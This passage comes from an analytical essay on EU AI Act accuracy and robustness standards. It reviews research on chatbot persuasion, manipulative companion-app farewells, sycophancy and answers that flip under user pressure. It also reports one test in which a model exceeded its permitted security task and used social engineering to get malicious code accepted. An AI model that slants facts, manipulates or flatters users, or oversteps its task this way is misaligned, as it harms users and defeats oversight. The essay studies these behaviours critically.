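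Models also slant true facts to serve an aim, even when nobody suggests how. Giannouris and colleagues gave models an institution's aim, such as raising enrolment, and scored the wording of each fact from −1 (unfavourable to the aim) to 1 (favourable). They then compared the scores with those for the same model's neutral summary. GPT-5.4 shifted by 0.20 and DeepSeek v4, in its slower reasoning mode, by 0.30. They tested only the texts, so how much such wording would sway a reader is unknown.

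### Manipulative tactics and their success

If true statements can mislead, a standard might look for manipulative tactics instead. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether such tactics predict successful persuasion, in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. They then talked for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one fund, and divided the money again. At the end they could stake a small bonus on their plan. The health task offered two invented food supplements, and participants could give up part of their pay to try one. In the public policy task, they could sign a petition and donate. A control group read information cards that favoured the same side as the model.

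Compared with the cards, the model did best in finance, where it changed more people's minds and persuaded more of them to stake the bonus. It did less well on public policy and worst on health. Akbulut and colleagues found that even a version instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone beat the cards on three of four measures in both finance and public policy. The model may not always have followed that instruction, but the result fits with what Costello and colleagues found about true statements.

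On public policy, the version told to manipulate used manipulative tactics more often than the other version, but its effect was not significantly greater. People changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned some group or cast doubt on their surroundings.

These links between single tactics and outcomes are weak evidence about what works, because the researchers did not assign the tactics at random. A model may use guilt when the other person is already resisting, in which case guilt would look ineffective even if it helped a little. The researchers also looked for these links only in exploratory tests and did not correct for the number of tests they ran. The comparison between the two versions is stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to them. A rule that capped the share of manipulative replies would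 have clearly separated the two versions, but it would have given a regulator almost no information about which one changed more minds on public policy.

Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference, while most comparisons between the UK and the US did not. On health and public policy, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than the others but were more willing to act. A tester who measured only beliefs would have thought they were less susceptible. A European standard would face a similar problem, since a provider could test its chatbot on Irish adults, for example, and sell it in Greece.

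### Pressure at the moment of leaving

The same remark can be harmless at one point in a conversation and manipulative at another. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They first checked that people say goodbye to software. In three collections of real conversations, 11% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations.

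In an audit of six popular companion apps, researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected the companions' replies to 1,200 of these farewells, and 37% used one of six tactics to keep the user talking, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a hook for the user's curiosity. They then tested similar replies on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The tactics increased activity after the goodbye, such as the number of messages people wrote or how long they stayed, by up to 14 times. That multiple may make the effect sound bigger than it is, since people presumably write very little after saying goodbye otherwise. The extra activity was explained by anger and curiosity, not enjoyment.

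These cases contain almost no claims for an accuracy test to check. "You're leaving already?" says nothing that could be false, and a friend might say it at a party without objection. It becomes pressure because it follows the user's goodbye and the app benefits from keeping the user. A grader needs only the goodbye and the reply to spot it, so this is one of the easier kinds of conversational influence to test for.

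De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to leave the app for good, especially when the language was coercive or needy. A company that tracks customer losses therefore has a reason to drop such language. It has less reason to drop "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you", which keeps people in the app by making them curious and annoys them less.

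### Repeated advice and weeks of use

Most of these experiments gave people one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas many people return to the same one for months. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five puzzles, mostly in physics and probability, with the same adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong.

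When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which model to trust, following the reliable one 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, a gap that could be due to chance. People seemed largely unable to tell good advice from bad by listening to it. Feedback on savings decisions takes years to arrive and never shows what the other choice would have brought.

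Trust in the models started high and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes, which is a problem for average accuracy scores. In the first experiment, 24 participants heard their adviser argue for a wrong answer after it had been right four times in a row, and their confidence moved towards that answer by about 46 points on average. Such an adviser is right in 80% of its conversations, but its good start gives people no reason to doubt it in the fifth. The group was small, and participants had felt unsure about the last puzzle from the start, so the shift would probably be smaller for firmer opinions. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the persuasion strategy most closely associated with success.

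Flattery can do harm even when the model isn't arguing for anything. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people's reactions to sycophantic and less sycophantic advice about a personal conflict. The sycophantic advice made people surer that they were in the right, by 1.08 points on the study's rating scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.53 points. They also rated the model's answers as better, trusted it more, and were 0.51 points more likely to say they would return to it for advice. The effect on people's belief that they were right was larger among those who already viewed AI favourably.

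These are intentions, and some participants may have apologised anyway. The ratings are still worrying, because the users who might have complained about the advice liked it, and a fact-checker cannot mark "you had every reason to be angry" as false. If a provider trains its model on such ratings, it will teach the model to flatter.

There is less evidence on use over several weeks. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) followed 149 people for five weeks. The researchers encouraged 89 of them to use a commercial chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, for social and emotional conversations, while the other 60 carried on as usual. Among the active users, perceived attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points and the sense that AI is empathetic rose by 26. The study was exploratory and relied on self-reports, and people who agreed to confide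 in a chatbot for five weeks may want to report that it had an effect.

The AI Security Institute has also run longer trials. In a talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, one of its researchers describes a pattern like addiction, in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less (Gausen, 2025). People became most attached to models that behaved like a friend to a moderate degree. If these results hold, a provider that tested only the coldest and warmest versions of its companion could miss the one that people find hardest to leave. Tests would also need to measure time spent in the app and enjoyment separately, since one can rise while the other falls.

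The comparison with addiction needs some caution. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that these bonds can matter a great deal to people, but found that the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They describe a wide range of involvement instead. A standard meant to prevent "addiction" to chatbots would therefore have to define its own measure, since psychologists haven't settled on one.

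### Laboratory effects and ordinary life

Even the well-measured effects may be smaller outside the laboratory, partly because they fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. That is a lasting effect for a nine-minute chat, but measuring people only at the end of the conversation would give a figure more than twice as large as the effect that remained a month later.

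The other main doubt is about attention, which Simon argues is difficult to get, whereas persuading someone is easy once you have it. Experimenters get attention by paying people. Payment only partly explains their results, because participants in the political study could collect their fee after two turns and stayed for seven on average. But they had signed up for a study, and few voters seek out a debate with an AI about planning law. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is far too small to imply mass manipulation of voters.

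Tadepalli goes further and concludes that laboratory persuasion does not carry over to the real world. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if the models persuaded people as well in practice as in studies, we should see the results. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such results. Linch (2026) is more cautious in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Linch thinks AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but that researchers understand its persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

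The guarded view seems better supported. An election has no control group, and a shift of a few points among the minority of voters who discussed it with a chatbot would be very hard to detect in the result. Reports of misuse don't resolve the question either. The AI Security Institute lists cases of state-linked groups using AI to get hired under false identities and of extremists using it to recruit, but notes that such examples don't show how effective the influence was. In one of the institute's own tests in the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a security challenge went beyond its permitted task and used social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Nobody had to pay for the maintainer's attention, because maintainers read other people's code as part of their job.

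Attention also looks like less of a problem for the products a safety standard would cover than for political campaigns. Someone who asks a chatbot about his credit card wants the answer, and a lonely person may open a companion app every evening. Such users may well pay closer attention than paid participants do. In one respect, though, the experiments exaggerate the danger. In most of them, researchers told the model to persuade, which an ordinary chatbot usually isn't told to do, so the results show what a system can do when directed rather than what it does by default. Research on sycophancy comes closer to everyday use, because a model can flatter people without being told to change their minds.

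## Three meanings of accuracy, and what each can cover

In these experiments, accuracy meant the share of a model's claims that were true. Engineers often use the word for the share of a system's answers that match an answer key, and the European Commission has given it a broader meaning in its work on the AI Act. A product can do well on two of these measures and badly on the third.

### One chatbot, three scores

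Suppose a company sells a chatbot for people who feel unwell and are unsure whether they need a doctor. Its statistical accuracy is the share of its outputs that match a reference answer. To measure this, testers write 1,000 short cases, and doctors judge 10 of them to be urgent. The chatbot marks 20 cases as urgent, including 8 of the doctors' 10. With 12 false alarms and 2 missed emergencies, it is wrong on 14 of the 1,000 cases, so its accuracy is 98.6%.

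A program that told everyone to wait would score 99%. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, describe the same problem with a skin cancer app that has a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that a program that never detected it could score about as well. Two other metrics, recall and precision, expose the trick. Recall is the share of real emergencies that the chatbot finds, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. A common metric called F1 combines them:

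F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.53

The program that tells everyone to wait finds no emergencies, so its F1 is 0. That makes F1 a better guide here than the share of correct answers. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, although a missed heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary trip to the doctor. Someone has to decide how much worse, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues stress that this is a value judgement, even though the formula looks technical.

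Factual accuracy is the share of a system's statements that are true. Fact-checkers might take 500 statements from the chatbot's replies and find that 490 are true, a score of 98%. They would catch an invented dose, but not a question the chatbot should have asked and didn't.

Task accuracy is how well a system does the job its provider designed it to do. If the job is to get people to the care they need in time, testers have to find out what users did. Suppose a 58-year-old woman writes one evening that she has heartburn and feels exhausted. The chatbot replies that heartburn is common and usually harmless. Later she mentions that her jaw aches, and it tells her that stress can make people clench their jaws. After ten friendly replies containing only true statements, she goes to bed, although she is having a heart attack. A written test case would have listed the three symptoms together,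 and the chatbot might well have marked it as urgent.

| Meaning | What testers check | Result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | Sorting of 1,000 written cases | 98.6% correct | How real people describe symptoms, and what they do next |
| Factual accuracy | 500 statements from replies | 98% true | Missing questions and missing facts |
| Task accuracy | 100 users who needed urgent care | 70 sought it in time | What they would have done otherwise, and effects outside the task |

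### From the designed task to the outcome

In its June 2025 request for standards, the European Commission defines accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". The Commission adds that this "should not be confused with 'statistical accuracy'", which it regards as one possible metric among several. The definition supports an argument for bringing some conversation-level effects under Article 15:

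1. Accuracy is a system's capability to perform its designed task.
2. For some systems, the designed task is an outcome for the person, such as getting care in time.
3. Providers must measure accuracy with metrics that suit the task.
4. Scores for single replies do not show whether the person reached the outcome.
5. Providers of such systems must therefore measure accuracy on the outcome.

Replies can get equal scores and still have very different effects on people, so step 4 is fairly safe. The earlier steps are easier to challenge.

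CEN and CENELEC must follow the Commission's definition of accuracy when they write the standards, but courts need not, and Article 15 does not define the term. Recital 74 of the AI Act supports the Commission's reading, because lawmakers wrote there that the systems' accuracy should be appropriate "in light of their intended purpose". Accuracy would be hard to judge by a system's purpose if it meant only a count of correct outputs.

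Testers can learn what a chatbot can do from its results under stated conditions, just as we learn what a car's brakes can do by stopping cars on a test track. A provider could also object that a capability is not a result, since a capable chatbot may have users who ignore it. That objection is a reason to specify which users and conditions count, but it doesn't justify leaving outcomes out.

The weakest premise is step 2, because the provider chooses the task. The company with the health chatbot could say it designed the product to give general information about symptoms. By that description, the chatbot would have performed its task perfectly for the woman with the jaw ache. Trials with real users cost more than tests on written cases, so a provider saves money by describing a task that ends when the reply appears on the screen.

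Advertising limits this move somewhat, because it helps determine a system's intended purpose. A company that promises customers faster access to the right care will struggle to argue that it built only an information service. But this does little to constrain providers who advertise vaguely.

Providers choose the metrics as well. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that Annex IV of the Act requires a provider to list its accuracy metrics in the technical documentation and justify them for the specific system. But neither the Act nor any existing standard prescribes a metric for a given use or a form for the justification. Most providers of stand-alone systems assess themselves, so perhaps nobody outside the company will read the justification before launch. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether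 anyone was developing them.

Under the Commission's request, the standards must require providers to "validate the effectiveness of accuracy metrics and levels", a phrase that could be used to demand more. On a strict reading, a provider that relies on a substitute for the real task, such as written cases, has to show that results on the substitute track performance on the real task. The health company would need, at least once, to compare its scores with what users did. On a looser reading, the provider would only need to show that it calculated the scores reliably. The people drafting the accuracy standard can choose either reading, and the strict one would help a lot with step 3.

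Article 15 of the AI Act also requires providers to declare their accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use. A clinic that buys the health chatbot could then see that the company had tested it only on written cases, and could ask why. The woman with the jaw ache probably wouldn't see the instructions, because providers write them for the organisations that deploy their systems.

Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is more limited than it seems, because an accuracy figure doesn't measure how much the chatbot changed what users did. In the example, 70 of the 100 users who needed urgent care sought it in time. If 80 of 100 similar people would have done so without the chatbot, it made things worse by 10 percentage points. A declared task accuracy of 70% would not reveal this, because the Commission's definition doesn't include a comparison.

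A provider can use a comparator when deciding what level of accuracy is "appropriate". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a melanoma detector that would have to beat dermatologists if it replaced their yearly check-ups, but could need a lower level of accuracy if it only supplemented visits to a general practitioner. By the same reasoning, a provider would compare the health chatbot with whatever its users would otherwise have relied on, perhaps a nurse on a telephone line. The provider would still have to decide whether to compare it with an average nurse or the best one, and whether it must do better for every group of users. Annex IV does require figures for relevant groups, which is important because a chatbot might serve people who describe their symptoms clearly but fail those writing in a second language.

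Task accuracy also leaves out anything outside the task. If the companion app's task is to keep the widower company, it performs very well by talking with him every evening, and his absence from choir practice doesn't lower its score. Even if Article 15 applied to such apps, an accuracy test would cover the effects the provider intended and miss most of the others.

### A chatbot whose task is to change votes

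Step 2 of the argument is strongest for a campaign chatbot, which Annex III covers because its provider intends it to influence votes. That provider can't easily claim it only meant to supply information.

If a campaign chatbot's task is to win votes, and accuracy means how well it does that task, Article 15 would reward the effect that led lawmakers to put these systems on the list. Suppose that, compared with no conversation, one chatbot wins over 2 of every 100 undecided voters and a rival product wins over 6. The rival is three times as good at the task. A chatbot that persuaded nobody could fail Article 15 for lack of accuracy, while the rival would pass. The rival's provider would even have to declare the figure in the instructions for use, where it would also serve as advertising.

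A provider that pursued task accuracy might have to sacrifice factual accuracy. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccuracy rose along with persuasion, so the campaign chatbot with the best task accuracy could easily have the worst factual accuracy.

One solution is to read "appropriate" as setting a maximum as well as a minimum, as it does for a dose of medicine. This reading is awkward because Article 15 requires systems to "achieve" an appropriate level, which sounds like a minimum. Neither the Act nor the request contains a figure for how much persuasion would be too much.

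A provider could also say that a campaign chatbot's purpose is to win votes but its task is to explain the candidate's programme correctly. That would remove the perverse incentive, but the test would no longer involve voters, and the provider could go back to scoring replies. An accuracy requirement alone is therefore inadequate for campaign chatbots, because it either rewards persuasion or fails to measure it, depending on how the provider describes the task.

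Other election systems don't raise this problem. For an application that matches voters to parties, task accuracy is the share of voters it matches with the party closest to their views. If someone changes her vote after a correct match, the application has done what she used it for.

A tutoring system is an even easier case. Annex III covers systems that evaluate what pupils have learned, including those that use the results to steer the pupils' learning. Suppose such a mathematics tutor comes in two versions. The first gives the full solution as soon as a pupil gets stuck, while the second asks questions until the pupil finds it. On a test taken without help a month later, 50 of 100 pupils who used the first version pass, compared with 70 of 100 who used the second. A fact-checker would find no errors in either version, but the second would score higher on a measure of task accuracy because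 more of its pupils passed.

The outcome measure works well for the tutor because the pupil, the school and the provider all want the pupil to learn, and because mathematics has right answers. It would work less well for a history tutor, which could raise exam marks while giving pupils a slanted view of a civil war. It works badly for the campaign chatbot, whose users may want information while its provider wants their votes. Task accuracy protects people when they would endorse the outcome the provider designed the system to produce, but the Commission's definition doesn't include that condition.

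### What the reference to risk can repair

The Commission accompanied the definition with a requirement that the choice of accuracy metrics and levels take account of the risks a system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights. In the general requirements of its request, the Commission also includes democracy among the fundamental rights that the standards should help protect. Drafters therefore have a basis for considering harm to voters in an accuracy standard.

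How much this helps depends on what the risk is supposed to change. It might only set the required level of accuracy, so that more dangerous systems must be more accurate. That is sensible for the health chatbot, where a missed emergency can kill someone. It would make matters worse for the campaign chatbot, where accuracy means persuasiveness. Because elections are important, the standard would require the chatbot to be highly persuasive.

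The risk might instead help determine what counts as success. A provider could count a voter as won over only if she had heard no false claims. If 4 of the 6 voters won by the more persuasive chatbot had heard one, its score would fall to 2, so persuading people with falsehoods would not raise the score. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a related technique for melanoma, in which developers multiply the penalty for one kind of error by a factor that reflects its importance. They note that some ethicists deny that a patient's death can be weighed against efficiency in this way. People would presumably disagree at least as much about how heavily to weigh the deception of a voter.

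A rule that excluded votes won with false claims would be an improvement, but a chatbot could still mislead voters by choosing which truths to tell. Costello and colleagues restricted a model to accurate arguments, and it still promoted conspiracy theories. To exclude votes won through selective truths, the drafters would have to define fair persuasion. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, European standards bodies usually avoid such hard questions about values.

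People also don't ordinarily call a system less accurate because it is dangerous. The harm seems to fit better under risk management, a separate requirement in Article 9. The Commission defines risk there as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it wants the standards to reflect the links between requirements. An accuracy standard could therefore require the provider of a campaign chatbot to include the chatbot's measured effect in its risk assessment. The 6 voters in 100 would then count as evidence of exposure to a possible harm, regardless of how they count under accuracy. This seems to be the best fix available, because the provider needs the measurement anyway. The request permits this approach but does not clearly require it.

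### Metrics in the international draft

Much depends on the standards themselves. The draft closest to chatbots is ISO/IEC DIS 23282, on the accuracy of natural language processing (software that handles human language). Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, are developing it, and it may also be adopted as a European standard. According to *ISO/IEC DIS 23282 AI*, a summary on StandICT.eu, a site that follows standards work, the draft is about measuring the quality of a system's results to assess its "functional suitability". That term could cover some outcomes, because ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023) includes appropriateness as well as correctness in functional suitability. One could ask, for example, whether a health chatbot's replies are appropriate for getting someone to a doctor.

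DIN, the German standards institute, sells the full draft of *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) but publishes its table of contents. The draft lists dozens of metrics, including F1, BLEU, ROUGE and mean opinion scores, and then applies them to tasks ranging from language identification to lip-reading. The clause on questions and dialogues covers about three of some 117 pages, as many as the part on speech synthesis. Although its heading mentions dialogues, its only subclauses after a general introduction are on answering questions and generating multimedia content from prompts.

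ROUGE, one such metric, measures shared wording rather than meaning. Its simplest form, ROUGE-1, is the share of words in a reference text that also occur in the system's text. Suppose the reference reply for an emergency is "Do not wait. Call an ambulance now." A chatbot that replies "Do not call an ambulance now. Wait." gives the opposite advice but scores 100%, because it uses all seven words. "Ring 112 immediately" scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference, even though it gives the same advice.

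ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words, which lowers the dangerous reply's score to 67%, still far above the safe one's. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, works in the other direction, measuring how many of the system's word sequences occur in the reference. The draft also includes metrics such as BERTScore, which compare numerical representations of meaning and would score "ring 112" as close to "call an ambulance". These are better tools for many purposes, but they too compare one text with another and take no account of the person who has to decide whether to call the ambulance.

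The clause on human evaluation does involve people, but mainly as judges of quality. It names the mean opinion score, which is the average of their ratings, and its other methods come from audio testing, such as rhyme tests that check whether listeners can tell similar words apart. If a provider applied opinion scores to a chatbot's advice, flattery would probably do well, as it did in the experiment on personal conflicts.

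A table of contents doesn't show what the clauses require, and the parts on quality criteria and on systems with several components might allow for whole conversations. A deeper difficulty is that this draft and the Commission use "task" differently. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Natural Language Processing* (2024), a set of slides from the responsible committee, presents language tasks, such as translating or summarising, as the foundation of a family of documents. One document describes the tasks, and DIS 23282 covers how to evaluate them. In the Commission's definition, the task is whatever the provider built the product to do. The health chatbot's task is answering questions in the ISO sense and getting people to medical care in the Commission's sense, and a provider could test the first and present the result as proof of the second.

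Two features of the EU system reduce this danger. The Commission lets European drafters base a harmonised standard on an international one only if the international standard is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. Also, DIN's table of contents for the draft shows no Annex Z linking the draft's clauses to the Act, so a good ROUGE score would not by itself give a provider the presumption of conformity. The draft would matter more if the main European accuracy standard referred providers to the draft's methods.

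### The European accuracy draft

That main standard will be part of prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework", which its drafters have reorganised more than once. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry begun in May 2025, puts accuracy and robustness together in Part 2. *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, the Serbian standards institute's (ISS) entry for the same text, gives 6 January 2026 as the end of the comment period. By July 2026, Part 2 had become a standard on transparency, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, listed no part on accuracy.

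Accuracy returned as a separate Part 4 on 4 August 2026, when DIN recorded the start of work on it. Work on robustness, as Part 5, began the same day. The entry for Part 4 has no draft attached, but StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned content as terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector.

The old arrangement still causes confusion. DIN has kept the title "Accuracy and robustness" for Part 2, but the abstract is about transparency and the draft is dated January 2027. Someone who orders the accuracy standard by its title may therefore receive the one on transparency. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, published its *Robustness guideline* before the latest changes, and it also refers providers to the joint Part 2.

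Part 4, on accuracy, is well behind the neighbouring parts. The part on human oversight was already open for public comment until 7 October 2026, as DIN records, while accuracy had only just become a separate project. Part 4 looks likely to miss CEN and CENELEC's latest target, and it may not be ready before the Commission's request expires. The delay helps anyone who wants the standard to deal with conversations, because the text can still be changed.

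A standard that covers every sector is unlikely to set a pass mark for health chatbots, let alone campaign chatbots. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standards to set out a procedure and leave the choice of metrics and thresholds to providers and, in the end, to the authorities. AESIA, a national authority, takes a similar approach in its early guidance on accuracy, which it describes as a set of measures to stop a system's performance from falling below its specifications once it is in use. The guidance is useful if those specifications include effects on users, but a provider whose specifications include only written cases can follow it faithfully and learn nothing about those effects.

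### The accuracy paradox

Some legal scholars think regulators rely too much on accuracy. Regulators and AI companies pursue accuracy to reduce hallucination, the tendency of models to produce fabricated or misleading text. In *Accuracy paradox*, which develops an argument from the 2025 paper *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2026) argue that this effort can distract from less obvious harms and even make some of them worse. They still want accurate systems, but with other safeguards too.

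Their best example of accuracy making things worse is misplaced trust. As systems improve, they argue, people check the answers less. Suppose one chatbot gives 40 wrong answers in 1,000, and its wary users catch 30, so they act on 10. A better chatbot gives only 20 wrong answers in 1,000, but its users have stopped checking, so they act on all 20.

Li and colleagues also describe a "blind spot" for answers that are not inaccurate but still influence people. They mention a user who reported that ChatGPT had recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer called this a hallucination and said the company did not do advertising. Whatever the cause, a recommendation can contain the right name, price and link and still steer someone who didn't ask for it. Li and colleagues add that tests of single answers miss how a model adapts to a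 user over time, and that millions of people who get the same mainstream answers may come to think more alike.

The experiments on persuasion support the claim that accuracy is not enough. They give less support to the claim that pursuing accuracy does harm, since the accuracy instruction that Costello and colleagues tested made a model much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Li and colleagues blame flattery on training that rewards models for pleasing people, which is a different goal from accuracy. The small experiment by Jones and colleagues gives some evidence of misplaced trust, but people may still be better off trusting a reliable adviser too much than doubting an unreliable one.

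The main reply to the paradox is that it concerns factual and statistical accuracy more than task accuracy. Li and colleagues tie it to "a narrow understanding of accuracy", and most of their examples involve true statements or benchmark scores. Under the Commission's definition, a health chatbot that leads a woman having a heart attack to go to bed has failed, even if all its statements were true. A chatbot designed to help people cook has also failed if it instead sells them a nutrition programme.

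The reply works only when the provider's aim is good. If a company designed the cooking chatbot to sell nutrition programmes, the recommendation was a success, and greater task accuracy would mean more sales. The campaign chatbot is the same kind of case. The reply also doesn't answer the worry about people coming to think alike, because a provider could measure the right outcome for each person and still miss a change that is harmful only when it happens to everyone.

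The reply also depends on the standards following the Commission's definition. If Part 4 refers chatbot providers to F1 and ROUGE and includes no measure of what happened to the user, Li and colleagues' criticism will apply to the accuracy standard after all.

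## Whether robustness includes what happens between a system and its user

A health chatbot may tell a woman to call an ambulance, then agree with her when she insists that it is only stress. It would get a perfect score on a test that checked only first answers. Article 15 also requires robustness under changing conditions, and the user is the condition that varies most for a chatbot.

### A narrow and a broad reading of Article 15(4)

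Under the fourth paragraph of Article 15 of the AI Act, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". These may occur in the system or its surroundings, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". (Natural persons are human beings, as opposed to companies.)

On a narrow reading, people matter here only as a source of bad input that the system should cope with, such as a date in the wrong format or the same query sent fifty times. "Errors" and "faults" are engineers' words for malfunctions, and the only measures the paragraph names are technical redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans. A backup would not fix a chatbot that gives in too easily, because the copy would have the same flaw.

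Early guidance mostly follows the narrow reading. A checklist for providers of hiring systems, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), lists "rapid repeated queries" and unusual use patterns by authorised persons among the things a system should withstand. AESIA (2025) describes a system that detects false complaints. The tester randomly changes 5% of the words in a complaint and checks how the output changes.

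On a broad reading, the system must also hold up when people behave in ordinary ways, such as insisting or telling their story in pieces. The word "inconsistencies" fits this reading, since a chatbot that changes its answer from yes to no on the same facts because the user insisted has been inconsistent. *Recital 75*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also supports it by referring to resilience to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" and including "unexpected situations" among the causes. Even AESIA lists a property it calls reachability, which is whether a system that acts step by step in response to its environment (for a chatbot, mostly the user) reaches its goals and avoids failure.

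The fifth paragraph of Article 15 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's weaknesses. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, accordingly assign unintentional causes to robustness and attacks to cybersecurity. A user who keeps insisting on a mistaken claim doesn't fit neatly into either category, because he acts deliberately but is allowed to use the system and doesn't want to break it. If the fourth paragraph excludes him, neither paragraph covers him, which would be odd because the fourth specifically mentions interaction with people.

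The broad reading therefore seems better, at least for a system that drops correct answers under pressure. But even that reading applies only where there is an error, fault or inconsistency, and the chatbot that talked the man out of paying off his credit card was never inconsistent. One could call its one-sidedness "undesirable behaviour", but that phrase comes from a recital, which can help interpret a duty but can't create one.

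### Whether a conversation is a feedback loop

Article 15(4) also requires providers to reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", but only for systems that continue to learn after release. The standard example is a system that sends police patrols to one district. The patrols record more crime there, and the system learns from their records to send even more patrols.

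Similarly, in a conversation the model reads its own earlier replies before it writes the next one, and those replies also affect what the user says. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives evidence of the effect on the model, using maths problems whose details arrived over several messages. Performance partly recovered when the researchers removed the model's past replies, and in the cases that recovered, those replies had often distracted or confused it.

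The obstacle is the word "learn". An ordinary chat doesn't change the numbers that training set inside the model, so engineers wouldn't usually call it learning. The wording clearly covers a provider that retrains its model on users' ratings, which can reward flattery. It may or may not cover a chatbot that saves notes about a user for later conversations, because the model stays the same but earlier conversations change how the chatbot behaves towards that user.

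A single chat with a fixed model probably falls outside the sentence on feedback loops. Nolte and colleagues also read that sentence as limited to systems that keep learning, but they leave open the possibility that the general duty in Article 15(1), to perform consistently throughout the lifecycle, covers feedback loops in other systems. A provider would reply that lawmakers who limited the specific rule to learning systems can hardly have meant the general duty to remove that limit. The provider could also dispute whether "biased" applies. Leaning towards whatever the user said last is a bias in the everyday sense, but lawmakers may have meant discrimination.

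### From altered inputs to difficult users

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that calling a system robust means little until someone specifies what must stay stable and against which changes. They compare two programs that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested one on deliberately manipulated images. The other was trained on chest X-rays from China and tested on X-rays from the United States. Both tests compared performance before and after the change, but a program could pass one and fail the other.

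The usual technical definition has the same two parts:

P(normal) − P(d) ≤ ε, for every disturbance d in the set D

P is a measure of performance, such as the share of correct answers. D is the set of disturbances the system must withstand, and ε is the largest drop in P the tester will accept. For example, an image classifier's accuracy might have to fall by no more than 2 percentage points when someone rotates the pictures by up to five degrees.

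A tester can extend this to dialogue by letting d be a way the user behaves over many turns. It has to be a rule for choosing the next message, such as "object to whatever the chatbot has just said" or "mention one fact at a time", rather than a fixed list of messages. P then becomes performance at the end of the conversation, and the normal case is a user who gives all the facts at once and accepts the answer.

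Suppose a benefits office uses a chatbot to assess who is eligible for housing support, which is a high-risk use. A woman asks whether she qualifies, and the chatbot correctly tells her she does. She doesn't believe it and objects five times ("I'm sure I earn too much") without adding any facts. A tester runs 100 such cases, each starting with a correct answer, and records when the chatbot reverses its answer.

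| Objection | Answers that flip | Answers still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96 |
| 2 | 6 | 90 |
| 3 | 8 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 75 |
| 5 | 5 | 70 |

If no answer flips back, 30 of the 100 applicants leave with the wrong answer, and some of them will never apply. The chatbot fails with a tolerance of 10 points. A tester who averaged all 600 replies would find only 87 wrong ones and report a score of 85.5%.

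The tester also needs a control, because models' answers vary somewhat at random. If 6 of the 100 answers would have flipped after a neutral request to answer again, the objections account for only 24 of the 30 flips. The tester also needs cases in which the chatbot should change its answer, because the first answer was wrong or the applicant has produced a payslip that disqualifies her. Without them, a chatbot that never changed its answer would pass the test despite getting these cases wrong.

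*FIGS* (2026) criticizes an earlier test, SYCON Bench, which records the round in which a model first abandons its position over five rounds of pushback and how often it changes sides. The test's simulated user never offers a good reason to change, so a model that would ignore good reasons gets the same score as one that resists only bad ones.

### Performance when the facts arrive in pieces

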